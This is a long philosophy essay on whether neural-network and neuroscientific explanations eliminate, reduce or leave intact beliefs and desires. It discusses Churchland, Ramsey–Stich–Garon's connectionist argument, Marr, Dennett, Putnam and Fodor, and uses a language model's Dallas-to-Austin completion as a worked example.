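# Whether neural-network explanations eliminate or relocate beliefs and desires

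## The question and the terms it needs

People usually explain what somebody does by citing beliefs and desires. Neuroscientists explain the same behaviour by events in nerve cells, and researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, explain a program's output by the numbers computed inside it. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether a neural explanation replaces an explanation by beliefs and desires, leaves it valid, or shows what beliefs and desires are.

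A woman looks out of the window before work, sees dark cloud and picks up an umbrella. Most people would say that she believed it was going to rain and wanted to stay dry. A neuroscientist with good enough instruments could explain the same action without mentioning rain. Light from the clouds excited cells in her retina, activity spread through the visual cortex and on to other areas, and signals from the motor cortex travelled down the spinal cord and closed her fingers round the handle. Nobody can yet give that account in full, but few doubt that there is one.

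*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides the second case. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". One explanation is that the model knows that Dallas is in Texas, knows that Austin is the capital of Texas, and is trying to complete the sentence correctly. The other is that, inside the model, patterns of activity that the researchers associate with Dallas strengthen patterns that they associate with Texas, and these, together with patterns for "capital", make "Austin" the most likely next word.

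The two explanations in each pair might compete, so that accepting the neural one means giving up the other. Or they might describe the same events in different words, as "she paid" and "she handed over a ten-pound note" do. The cases differ in which explanation is better established. Hardly anyone outside philosophy doubts that the woman has beliefs, but most of the neural explanation of her action has yet to be worked out. With the language model, researchers can read and alter every number in the computation, but many people doubt that it believes anything.

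### Attitudes, contents and vehicles

Beliefs and desires are the standard examples of propositional attitudes, which are states directed at something that can be true or false, such as that it will rain. Most are mundane, like the beliefs the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Philosophers commonly sort the attitudes into belief-like ones, such as suspecting and expecting, and desire-like ones, such as wishing and hoping. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* separates the two groups by their "direction of fit". A belief has to match the world, so someone who believes it will rain is mistaken if the sky clears instead. A desire sets a condition for the world to meet, so if she wants to stay dry and gets soaked, her desire is unsatisfied but not false. Philosophers call the everyday practice of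 explaining and predicting people's behavior by such states folk psychology.

The content of an attitude is what it is about, or what would make it true or satisfied. The vehicle is the state that carries the content, and Egan (2013) describes it as a physical state or structure with causal powers. Numerals, an example from the vision scientist David Marr (1982), illustrate the difference. The Arabic "37", the Roman "XXXVII" and the binary "100101" are three vehicles for the same content, the number thirty-seven. The choice of vehicle matters in practice because multiplication is easy with Arabic numerals and very hard with Roman ones.

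In *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, Hurley (1998) warns against reading the properties of a vehicle into its content, or the reverse. For example, a brain state that represents that it is raining is not itself wet. The essay *what the hell is a representation anyway* applies the same distinction to artificial networks. In an image classifier, the contents might include dog heads, curves and fur, and the vehicles are whatever aspects of the network carry those contents.

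The distinction between vehicle and content leaves two questions open. One is whether each belief has its own vehicle, as each word on a page has its own ink, or whether many beliefs share one physical basis. The other is whether content has any effect on what happens next, given that the vehicle has the causal powers.

Attitudes also differ in how long they last. The woman has believed for years that umbrellas keep off rain, and she went on believing it in her sleep. The thought that it was about to rain came to her at the window and was gone by the time she reached the bus stop. Philosophers call lasting attitudes dispositional and momentary ones occurrent. People ascribe lasting beliefs very freely. Drayson (2024), in *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction*, describes someone who has never considered whether oranges are green. We still credit that person with the belief that oranges are not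 green, because someone who lacked it might pick up an orange when asked for green fruit. A search for the neural basis of a lasting belief therefore can't be a search for an event that occurs whenever the person has the belief.

### What a neural network is

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. At any moment each unit has a value, its activation, and each connection has a strength, its weight. To compute its own activation, a unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In symbols, $a = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$, where the $x$'s are the incoming activations, the $w$'s are the weights, $b$ is the constant and $f$ is the rule. Suppose a unit with this rule receives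 activations of 1 and 0.5 over connections with weights of 0.8 and −0.6, and $b$ is zero. The total is 0.8 − 0.3, so the unit's activation is 0.5.

Engineers arrange the units in layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before. A language model first breaks a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and other layers process the information at each token. The last layer scores every token that might come next.

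An algorithm sets the network's weights during training. The network predicts the next token in a passage, and the algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model completes the sentence about Dallas, though no programmer programmed in the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas.

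In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, while the activations are new for every text. This suggests a rough match with the two sorts of attitude, since anything like a lasting belief about Austin would have to be stored in a language model's weights, and anything like a momentary thought would occur in its activations. Brains roughly fit the same scheme. The strengths of the connections between nerve cells correspond to weights and the firing of the cells to activations, although a brain's connections keep changing throughout life.

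Most single units take part in several unrelated jobs, so researchers look for contents in features instead. Features are directions or patterns in the activations that researchers can associate with a concept. Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute, with 30 million features, for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and labelled features by looking at the texts in which each one was active. The computational explanation of "Austin" therefore already sorts the activity under headings such as "Texas", which takes it some way beyond raw arithmetic. Whether such headings describe something in the network or only help a human reader follow the computation is disputed.

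### Whole agents and their parts

In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two levels of explanation for what people do. Explanations at the personal level are about the whole person, such as that she snatched her hand away because it hurt, or took the umbrella because she expected rain. Explanations at what he called "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system" are about how her parts work.

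Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction* describes the dispute Dennett was addressing. Psychologists in the 1960s had begun to break a person's capacities into smaller ones and assign these to subsystems. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's 1974 model of working memory is a later example. One component stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, another handles visual and spatial information, and a third coordinates the two. Critics objected that only whole people rehearse or coordinate anything, and that explaining an intelligent agent by smaller intelligent agents leads to a regress. Dennett replied that the parts behave enough like people to justify describing them in psychological terms. He added that the regress stops if each agent is explained by a team of simpler ones, until the simplest need no psychological description.

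On Drayson's reading, the distinction is between wholes and parts, and explanations of either can be psychological. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-personal*, instead takes personal explanation to be a distinct kind of explanation, which makes an action understandable by showing that the agent had reason to do it. She contrasts people with gases, whose behaviour can be explained both by the gas laws and by the motion of their molecules. According to Hornsby, people's actions have no such second explanation, because an account of events in the nervous system leaves out the person.

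Dennett's book contains support for both readings. According to *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026), he treats pain as a purely personal matter, with nothing of it left once we turn to nerves. He comes close to the opposite position on reasons, holding that a reason is the agent's real reason because an event with the same content is among the information-processing events that cause the action. In discussing consciousness, he replaces the ordinary word "aware" with two technical terms whose criteria are sub-personal. It is safest to use the distinction to mark two kinds of explanation and to leave their relation open. Drayson reads Dennett's original distinction this way, and *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) likewise argues against building contested theory into it.

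We can use the word "personal" without prejudging anything about machines. Drayson notes that most cognitive scientists use it to mean only the whole individual or system, and will ascribe competence in a language to an artificial system. Some philosophers, however, reserve it for rational agents whom we can hold responsible.

### Marr's three levels

Marr's *Vision* contains another well-known division into levels, which he introduces with a supermarket cash register. The top level, computational theory, covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what we expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not change if the goods reach the cashier in a different order or are sorted into two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Those conditions fix the operation as addition, however one writes the numbers. The middle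 level covers the representation and the algorithm. The register might use Arabic numerals and add them from the right, carrying where necessary. The bottom level covers the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as a register made of wires and transistors.

Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely and that some facts need an explanation at a particular level. For example, an explanation of the afterimage of a light bulb is mainly about physical mechanism. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, and few people would accept an explanation of the flipping that didn't mention the two possible three-dimensional interpretations.

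*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the scheme to trained networks. The claim that a model completes sentences grammatically belongs to the top level. A claim about its algorithm might be that it first locates the subject, then determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and then chooses the verb. A claim about implementation might be that a certain set of neurons encodes singular and plural. Which level counts as the bottom is still partly a matter of choice, because the "neurons" are numbers in a program that runs on chips.

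Marr's levels do not match the distinction between the personal and the sub-personal, so we cannot put the person at his top level and the brain at the bottom. Vision scientists such as Marr propose that early stages of vision turn information about light intensity into information about edges and surfaces. These steps form an algorithm over representations and can be described without mentioning nerve cells, but they are still sub-personal. People have no beliefs about the equations involved, as Drayson points out, and they cannot report the representations or reason from them. Even Marr's top level can describe a part of a person, because one can ask what edge detection computes and why without asking what the person wants. A step in an algorithm can also be something a whole person does, as when the child adding on paper carries the one.

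Showing that a theory of an algorithm holds on any hardware does not show that beliefs and desires are safe from neuroscience. The algorithm might bear no resemblance to folk psychology, which would threaten beliefs at Marr's middle, algorithmic level before anyone had looked at a neuron.

### What "eliminate" and "relocate" mean

Phlogiston is an example of elimination. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that things burned by releasing a substance they called phlogiston. Later chemists explained burning as combination with oxygen. Nothing in the new theory corresponded to phlogiston, so they concluded that it had never existed.

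Philosophers usually treat temperature, by contrast, as something that has been reduced and is no less real for that. In an ideal gas the average kinetic energy of the molecules' motion from place to place is $\tfrac{3}{2}kT$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is a constant. On this view, the temperature of the gas is the same thing as a fact about its molecules. Hornsby, though, uses the gas to show what persons are not like, and Marr uses it to argue that large-scale effects deserve a description at their own level, which need only be consistent with the small-scale one.

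Implementation, or realisation, is the relation between a program and a computer that runs it. The computer's states and the causal links between them make the program's description true. Two very different computers can run the same program. W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman used Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, to build a machine that plays tic-tac-toe by a standard algorithm that cannot lose, and an electronic computer can follow the same algorithm. If mental states are like programs in this respect, they are multiply realisable, meaning that different kinds of physical state can implement the same kind of mental state.

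"Relocate" is vaguer and can mean three things. The woman's belief that it will rain might be a state at an independent level of description, which her neurons implement but which has its own explanations. It might be a pattern in the whole agent, visible in what she does and would do, with no single inner item corresponding to it. Or it might be identical with a state of her brain, in which case we can learn from neuroscience where the belief was all along. A philosopher who accepts one of these may well reject the other two, so we need to know which one a speaker means before we can assess the claim that neuroscience "only relocates" beliefs.

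Five views divide most of the ground:

- Eliminativists hold that folk psychology is a false theory, that neuroscience will replace it, and that there are no beliefs or desires.
- Defenders of an independent psychology hold that beliefs and desires are real inner states with laws and explanations of their own, whatever physical states implement them.
- Others hold that to have a belief is to show a certain pattern in one's behaviour as a whole, whether or not a separate inner state matches it.
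- Reductionists of a local kind identify a mental state with one kind of neural state in humans and, where necessary, with another kind in another species.
- A fifth group keeps the inner states as causes of behaviour but denies that their content explains anything, so that the vehicle survives and what it is about drops out of the science.

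## The case that neural explanations replace beliefs and desires

The philosopher Paul Churchland gave the best-known defence of eliminativism in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). He argued that folk psychology is a theory, and a poor one. He thought a completed neuroscience may well replace it, along with beliefs and desires, without identifying them with anything in the brain.

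### Folk psychology as a poor theory

When we explain why the woman took her umbrella, Churchland argues, we rely on rough laws about what people with certain beliefs and desires do. He writes several of them out. For example, a person who fears that something is the case wants it not to be the case. He thinks these laws have the same form as laws in physics, and two of his examples show the parallel:

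- If a body has mass $m$ and a net force $f$ acts on it, it accelerates at $f/m$.
- If a person believes that $p$, and believes that if $p$ then $q$, she believes that $q$, barring confusion or distraction.

The law about believers holds for any propositions and relies on a logical relation between them, just as the law about bodies holds for any numbers and relies on an arithmetical relation between them.

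Treating folk psychology as a theory also explains how we know that other people have minds. The hypothesis that they have beliefs and desires predicts their behaviour better than rival hypotheses. But theories can be false, and Churchland denies that introspection protects this one. Someone who identifies a belief by introspection is applying learned concepts to her internal states. She may be as wrong as the people who looked at the night sky and were certain they saw the sphere of the stars turning.

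Churchland argues that folk psychology explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, differences in intelligence, perceptual illusions, or how someone catches a fly ball on the run. In his view, it has also made little progress. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, but over the last two or three thousand years they have stopped explaining anything but humans and the higher animals this way. Even there, he thinks, we explain one another hardly any better than Sophocles did. Folk psychology is also isolated, because physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience fit together into one account of the human animal in which beliefs and desires so far have no place.

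Some of these complaints are stronger than others. Few people have ever tried to explain catching a ball by beliefs about its path, and a theory isn't wrong about a subject it doesn't cover. Learning is a harder case for folk psychology, which treats it as acquiring and storing beliefs. A baby has to learn how to form and handle beliefs in the first place, unless, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed, infants already think in an inborn language. Churchland claims only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination. He accepts that its failures do not yet prove it false, and he doesn't rule out a successful reduction.

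### Alchemy, norms and self-refutation

A defender might reply that beliefs and desires are functional states, defined by their causal relations to perception, behaviour and other mental states. Such states could exist in many materials, so neuroscience could not replace them by describing just one. Churchland answers that an alchemist could have defended alchemy in the same way. Alchemists explained why metals shine and melt by a spirit they called mercury. Faced with modern chemistry, an alchemist might have redefined being "ensouled by mercury" as whatever state disposes a thing to reflect light, liquefy under heat and so on, and then declared this state independent of chemistry. If the same defence would have saved alchemy, it can't by itself show that a theory deserves saving. Churchland allows that the right account of cognition may be functional, but he expects it to resemble folk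 psychology about as much as chemistry resembles alchemy.

Other defenders hold that folk psychology describes how a rational person ought to think, so no account of neurons could compete with it. Churchland replies that a law can use logical relations without being a norm, just as the gas law uses arithmetical ones. We happen to value most of the patterns that folk psychology describes, but not all. For example, people who desperately want something and learn that they can't have it are usually devastated, and nobody considers that an ideal.

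A popular objection is that eliminativism refutes itself. According to the objection, a statement means something only if it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If eliminativism is true, there are no beliefs or intentions, so the statement of eliminativism is meaningless and can't be true. Paul Churchland replies that this assumes a theory of meaning built on folk psychology, which is what eliminativists dispute. He borrows a parallel from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people thought vital spirit distinguished the living from the dead. Someone could have argued that anyone who denies vital spirit must be dead if he is right, and that the dead assert nothing. That argument would have failed, because a living speaker does not need vital spirit. The parallel blocks the quick refutation, but eliminativists still have to explain what an assertion is if it doesn't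 express a belief.

### Thought as movement through activation space

Churchland sketched an answer in 1981. Suppose neuroscientists come to describe a brain's state as a set of "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions, with laws for how the solids move and change. A sentence that a speaker would confidently assert would then be a one-dimensional projection of one such solid, which carries some information about it and loses most. Churchland also imagined people giving up sentences altogether. The cable that joins the two halves of the brain has about 200 million fibres. Even if each fibre has only two possible states a second, the cable can carry about $2 \times 10^8$ bits a second, against fewer than 500 for spoken English. If the two hemispheres can learn to use such a channel, he reasoned, perhaps two brains with implants could too. He offered these stories as speculation, to make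 readers less inclined to think of thought in terms of sentences.

From about 1986, Paul Churchland could draw on working artificial neural networks. Matthew Brown (2026) sets out the account Churchland built on them in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. If a layer has three units with activations of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, those numbers are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. A layer of a thousand units gives a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Training arranges this space by similarity and difference, so it works as a map of whatever the network deals with. Concepts are dense regions of the map, and thinking is the transformation of one set of activations into another as activity passes through the weights. In a network that has learned to sort faces into male and female, typical faces of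 each kind fall well inside two regions and ambiguous faces fall near the border. The network can often give the right output even when the input is noisy or incomplete, and Churchland thinks this "vector completion" is how we draw conclusions that go beyond our evidence.

Brown, a former doctoral student of Churchland's, argues that the account suits language models. A model that continues the sentence about Dallas with "Austin" would be moving through a map of patterns in human language and of some of the knowledge people have put into it. If reasoning is just this kind of movement, the model reasons. Brown thinks that people who deny this often take reasoning to be an orderly series of sentence-like steps, the folk conception that Churchland rejected. He grants that today's networks differ from those of 1986, but thinks most of the changes matter little to the philosophy, since layers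 of units joined by weights still do the representing. He thinks the models' dependence on text matters more, because Churchland considered language a poor medium for representing the world, and language models get their knowledge second-hand through it.

Brown's case depends on Churchland's account being right about networks in general, and he allows that it may not survive closer scrutiny. Even if it does, it doesn't obviously support eliminativism. A region of the map that corresponds to female faces has content, and if thinking moves from one such region to another, then states with content cause other states with content. Churchland gives up the idea that these contents have the form of sentences, but someone who takes beliefs to be information-bearing states of any form could accept the map and still hold that beliefs exist. To show that there are no beliefs, an eliminativist has to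 say what a belief would need to be, and then show that the right theory of the mind contains nothing of the kind.

### From a false theory to no beliefs

Connectionism is the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue that if connectionist models of a certain sort are right about human memory, then there are no beliefs or other propositional attitudes.

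Ramsey and colleagues first consider when a theory's errors show that the things it describes don't exist. Ptolemy's astronomy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody thinks Copernicus and Galileo showed that Ptolemy's planets don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues call a change of theory ontologically conservative if the new theory keeps the things the old one described, or reduces them to something else, as happened with the planets and with temperature. A change is ontologically radical if the new theory has no place for them, as happened with phlogiston and with caloric, the elastic fluid that scientists once identified with heat. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling the two kinds of change apart. They admit that we can only compare the old things with the new ones and judge whether they are too different to be the same.

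Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument depends on what people ordinarily take beliefs to be. On their reading, people take beliefs to be functionally discrete states that have content and that cause other attitudes and, eventually, behaviour. They call this cluster of claims propositional modularity.

The evidence that beliefs are discrete is that we find it natural to speak of gaining or losing them one at a time. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues accept that he could not have had this belief without knowing about cars, keys and refrigerators. They claim only that, once he has this background, he can gain or lose the single belief.

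Common sense also allows a person to hold a belief without using it on a given occasion. Inspector Clouseau knows the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief is enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about which one he used, and that he may have relied on his belief about the train without thinking of the hotel at all. Similarly, Alice may want both to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, but go to the office only to talk to her assistant.

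Older models of memory fit this picture well. In the semantic networks of the psychologists Collins and Quillian, each proposition has its own node, with links to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete the node for "cats have paws" and leave everything else unchanged, or check whether a particular search of memory ever activated it. (Some philosophers, among them Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, deny that folk psychology needs discrete inner states at all.)

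### Network A and Network B

The argument applies only to connectionist models that meet three conditions. First, the network must spread its information widely over its weights and biases (a bias is a constant added into a unit's total). Second, its hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, must not individually stand for anything we would recognise. Ramsey and colleagues call this "subsymbolic", a word they take from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky 1988) describes models whose numbers correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use for the task. Third, the model's builders must offer it as a theory of cognition, not of how the brain implements some other psychological model. Otherwise the argument would fail, because the network might implement a program that has a separate state for each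 belief, and the beliefs would survive at the level of the program.

Ramsey and colleagues built Network A as an example of such a model. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each proposition is entered as a string of 16 ones and zeros. "Dogs have fur", for example, is 11000011 for dogs followed by 00001111 for fur. They trained the network on ten true propositions, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have fins", until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, Network A has 68 weights and five biases, and everything it has learned is stored in those 73 numbers. The network also gave the right answers for two propositions outside its training set, classifying "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

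They then trained Network B in the same way, with the same sixteen propositions and one more truth, "Fish have eggs".

Their first argument from these networks concerns causes. Whenever Network A classifies a proposition as true or false, many of its weights, biases and hidden units are involved, and each helps store information about many propositions. No part of the network stands for "Dogs have fur" alone. If Clouseau's memory worked like this, it would make no sense to ask whether his belief about the train or his belief about the hotel had led him to suspect the butler. The same problem arises for learning. A semantic network that learned "Fish have eggs" would have an extra node for it, but Networks A and B differ in many places, and none of those differences can be identified as the new belief.

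The other argument concerns kinds. People ordinarily group together everyone who believes that dogs have fur and generalise about them, just as chemists generalise about samples of copper. Philosophers call a predicate projectable if it is fit for use in such law-like generalisations. Networks A and B both store "Dogs have fur", as would any number of further networks trained on a few more or fewer propositions, each with different weights. According to Ramsey and colleagues, these networks share no projectable feature describable in connectionist terms. Connectionist theory would therefore provide no basis for a law about everyone who believes that dogs have fur.

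Neither argument shows that people lack beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues claim only that people lack them if memory works like Network A. They say it is too early to judge the models, and they expect some readers to reason in the other direction and conclude that memory can't work like Network A, because it is absurd to deny that people have beliefs. They mention Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, another critic of connectionism, as people who might welcome the argument for that reason. The conditional claim also lets them answer the complaint that the networks are toys. Critics doubted that such a network could learn thousands of propositions, and pointed out that someone can simply tell Henry where the keys are, whereas Network A needs retraining to take in one new fact. If these critics are right, memory doesn't work like Network A, but that doesn't refute the conditional claim.

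Language models have since removed most of the doubt about size, but their success does not show that the antecedent is true. That would require evidence that these models store information as Network A does and that human memory works the same way.

### Where beliefs might be hiding

Ramsey and colleagues consider three ways in which a network like theirs might contain separate beliefs. One is that it has a discrete code nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across distant memory addresses, so an onlooker would struggle to locate the sentence, but someone who knew the system could erase it and leave the others intact. They concede that a network could contain a hidden code like this, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they say critics need to show that such a code is likely, not just possible. Interpretability researchers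 now search trained language models for separate states with content, so people can test the possibility that Ramsey and colleagues conceded.

Another candidate is the pattern of activity in the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 (presumably hundredths), which fix a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point, so perhaps the point is the belief. Ramsey and colleagues reply that people keep their beliefs while thinking of other things, but a network has only one pattern of activity at a time, and has this one only while processing that proposition. The reply is convincing for lasting beliefs but much weaker for occurrent thoughts, such as the woman's thought at the window, which come and go as activations do.

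The last suggestion is to identify the lasting belief with a disposition to produce the pattern. Just as a sugar cube is soluble even when no water is nearby, the network is always disposed to reach a certain point when it receives a certain input. Ramsey and colleagues accept that dispositions last but deny that they are separate causes. The same weights underlie all of the network's dispositions, so the disposition for the belief about the train could not have contributed to Clouseau's inference while the one for the belief about the hotel did not.

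### Technical answers

The philosopher Andy Clark agreed that it must make sense to say which belief caused an action, but he didn't think this requires a separate part of the network for each belief. As Stich describes Clark's proposal in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. She would not have dialled if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she would have dialled even if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. So her belief about the crash was a cause and her belief about cats was not, however her brain stores them.

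Stich objects that this test fails when a person has two routes to the same conclusion, which he points out is common. Suppose Clouseau reasons from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so the test wrongly implies that the train belief was not a cause. In a semantic network, one could check which node was active, but Network A has no separate node for each belief. One could retrain it without "Dogs have legs" and see whether it still classifies "Cats have legs" as true. This would show how much its answer depends on what it learned about dogs, but would not identify a stored item that was active on one occasion and inactive on another.

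Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attack a different step of the argument. They take Ramsey and colleagues to assume that when the units and connections encoding one representation are causally active, every other representation encoded in them is active too. They offer a counterexample and suggest that folk psychology and connectionism are complementary theories with different limitations. The counterexample succeeds only if the things it shows to be causally separate are also distributed. If they are local parts of the model, the model fails the first of the three conditions, and the argument by Ramsey and colleagues does not apply to it.

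The problem with citing particular stored items to explain a network's behaviour, if there is one, may come from superposition rather than distribution, as Haybron (2000) argues in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*. Superposition means that the same weights store many items at once. A word processor distributes each sentence over many addresses, but no two sentences share an address, so each can still be erased or retrieved alone. Whether a network has discrete beliefs therefore depends much more on how far its stored items overlap, which can be a matter of degree, than on how widely each item is spread.

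Smolensky answered the argument about kinds. Stich, in *From connectionism to eliminativism* (1988), had warned that the success of Smolensky's own models could have radical consequences for folk psychology. Smolensky later argued that connectionist psychology does have projectable predicates that can serve for belief. The simplest networks show how an answer of this sort can work. Take a network with no hidden units, whose output for an input $x$ is

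$$f(w \cdot x + b), \qquad f(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the bias. The output is above 0.9 exactly when $w \cdot x + b$ is greater than $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The code for "Dogs have fur" contains eight ones. So a network of this kind accepts "Dogs have fur" by the 0.9 standard if, and only if, the weights on those eight inputs and the bias add up to more than about 2.2. Any two such networks that store the proposition share this property, however much their individual weights differ, and connectionist theory has no difficulty in stating it.

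Networks with hidden units, such as Network A, have no equally simple sum. The property also comes close to repeating that the network answers "true", so it is unclear how many laws one could base on it. And it does not weaken the argument about causes, because each weight contributes to the sums for many propositions. Stich and Warfield's *Reply to Clark and Smolensky* (1995) defended the original argument against both.

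### Stich's doubt about what any such argument can settle

If human memory works like Network A, and common sense is committed to propositional modularity, then common sense is wrong about beliefs. Concluding that there are no beliefs takes a further step, and Stich came to doubt that anyone could justify it.

The step needs a theory of reference, a theory of how words pick out things in the world. On a simple description theory, a term refers to whatever fits nearly everything the theory says about it. A few mistakes in our theory of beliefs would then mean that beliefs don't exist, but almost nothing else would exist either, since most current theories probably contain mistakes. The philosopher William Lycan prefers a causal-historical theory, on which a word refers to whatever stands at the start of the chain of uses that leads to ours. He expects "belief" to refer to some information-bearing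 inner state that may have only a few of the properties we ascribe to beliefs. On that theory, it is hard to see what could show that beliefs don't exist. One might even say that phlogiston exists and is oxygen, and that the old chemists were wrong about many of its properties.

In 1990 Ramsey, Stich and Garon assumed that the right theory of reference lay somewhere in between, but Stich withdrew this a year later. He thinks philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions, and that people have no clear intuitions in just the cases that matter. He suggests taking a theory you accept, imagining that its claims turn out false one after another, and asking at each stage whether its main term still refers to anything. In his experience, most people who try this soon have no clear opinion, though he admits that he lacks the data to defend this properly. If he is right, the worse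 folk psychology turns out to be, the less determinate it is whether "belief" refers to anything. Even if there were a fact about this, he doubts that it would be interesting, because the kind of reference that fits our intuitions is only one of many possible ways of matching words to things.

In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), Stich no longer found his own argument for eliminativism convincing. In *The Flight to Reference* (1998), Bishop and Stich extended the criticism to any argument that uses a theory of reference to show that a term does or does not refer, and then draws a conclusion about what exists. They hold that such arguments always leave a crucial step undefended.

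This is as awkward for Lycan as for the eliminativists, because his way of keeping beliefs also relies on a theory of reference. It does not affect the claim about memory. It is an experimental question whether people have separate inner states with content, some of which take part in an inference while others do not, regardless of whether we call those states beliefs.

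## The case that psychology is independent of its implementation

Paul Churchland complained that beliefs and desires have no place in the other sciences' account of human beings. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor had already given reasons to expect a mismatch between psychology and neuroscience even if beliefs and desires are real. In their view, psychology groups states by what they do, whereas neuroscience groups them by their physical make-up, so a good psychological category might match no single category in neuroscience.

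### Octopuses and pegs

In "Psychological Predicates" (1967), Putnam argued against the identity theory, which holds that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. If pain is one particular physical and chemical state, every creature that feels pain must be able to get into that state. But mammals, birds, reptiles and molluscs have very different brains, and Putnam thought it likely that they can all feel pain. The theory also requires a matching brain state for every kind of mental state, so a single counterexample would refute it. Hunger would be one if an octopus and a dog can both be hungry while their brains are in different kinds of physical state. Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state, which many kinds of matter could implement.

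The argument is probabilistic, and philosophers still dispute whether there are real cases of multiple realisation. It also assumes that the octopus's hunger and the dog's are the same kind of psychological state. Someone who thinks they are only loosely alike has no reason to accept the conclusion.

Putnam had another argument, which would apply even if only one kind of brain could have a mind. His example, which he used in 1973 and again in 1975, is a board with a square hole and a round hole, each an inch across, and a square peg slightly less than an inch wide. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the peg and the board are rigid and the peg's diagonal, about 1.41 times its width, is longer than the round hole's diameter. In principle, someone could instead describe every particle in the peg and the board and deduce from physics that the peg will never get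 through the round hole. Putnam denied that this deduction would explain anything, because an explanation has to bring out the relevant features and the deduction buries them under irrelevant detail.

Lugg points out in *Putnam on reductionism* that reductionists have an answer to this. They claim that higher-level laws can be derived from lower-level ones, and a derivation can succeed without being illuminating. Putnam also argued that laws such as those of economics can't be derived from physics alone, because they hold only under conditions that are accidental from the point of view of physics. The structure of a person's brain, for example, doesn't imply that the person lives under capitalism. Lugg replies that the pressure of a gas can't be derived from its molecules alone either, since it also depends on the container, yet most people accept that the theory of heat reduces to the theory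 of molecules. The peg example therefore shows which explanation to prefer, but not whether that explanation reduces to the other.

### Fodor on laws and kinds

Fodor's argument is about laws, so it does not depend on what makes an explanation illuminating. The subtitle of his paper, "The Disunity of Science as a Working Hypothesis", reverses the title of *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, an earlier paper by Paul Oppenheim and Putnam himself.

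*Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (Millikan, 2021) gives a simple case of successful reduction. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles if you mix it with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with NaHCO₃, sourness with the presence of H⁺ ions, and the gas in the bubbles with CO₂. The cooks' law then follows from chemistry.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, puts the general pattern in symbols. Let the law of the higher science be

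$$S_1x \to S_2x$$

which means that situations of kind $S_1$ bring about situations of kind $S_2$. To reduce it, we need a law of the lower science, $P_1x \to P_2x$, and two "bridge laws" that connect the vocabularies of the two sciences:

$$S_1x \leftrightarrow P_1x, \qquad S_2x \leftrightarrow P_2x$$

In the kitchen, $S_1$ is mixing baking soda with something sour, and $P_1$ is mixing NaHCO₃ with a source of H⁺ ions.

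Fodor doubts that economics, psychology and the other "special sciences" reduce to physics like this. His example is Gresham's law, often summarised as "bad money drives out good". If two coins have the same face value but one contains more precious metal, people tend to spend the poorer coin and keep the better one. Fodor doesn't mind whether the law is true, because any true generalisation about money would serve. He accepts that every monetary exchange is a physical event. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. If $S$ stands for "is a monetary exchange", the nearest thing to a bridge law is a long disjunction, a list joined by "or":

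$$Sx \leftrightarrow P_1x \lor P_2x \lor \dots \lor P_nx$$

Each $P$ describes one physical way of exchanging money. A law also has to cover cases that could arise but never do, so the list would need to include every possible currency.

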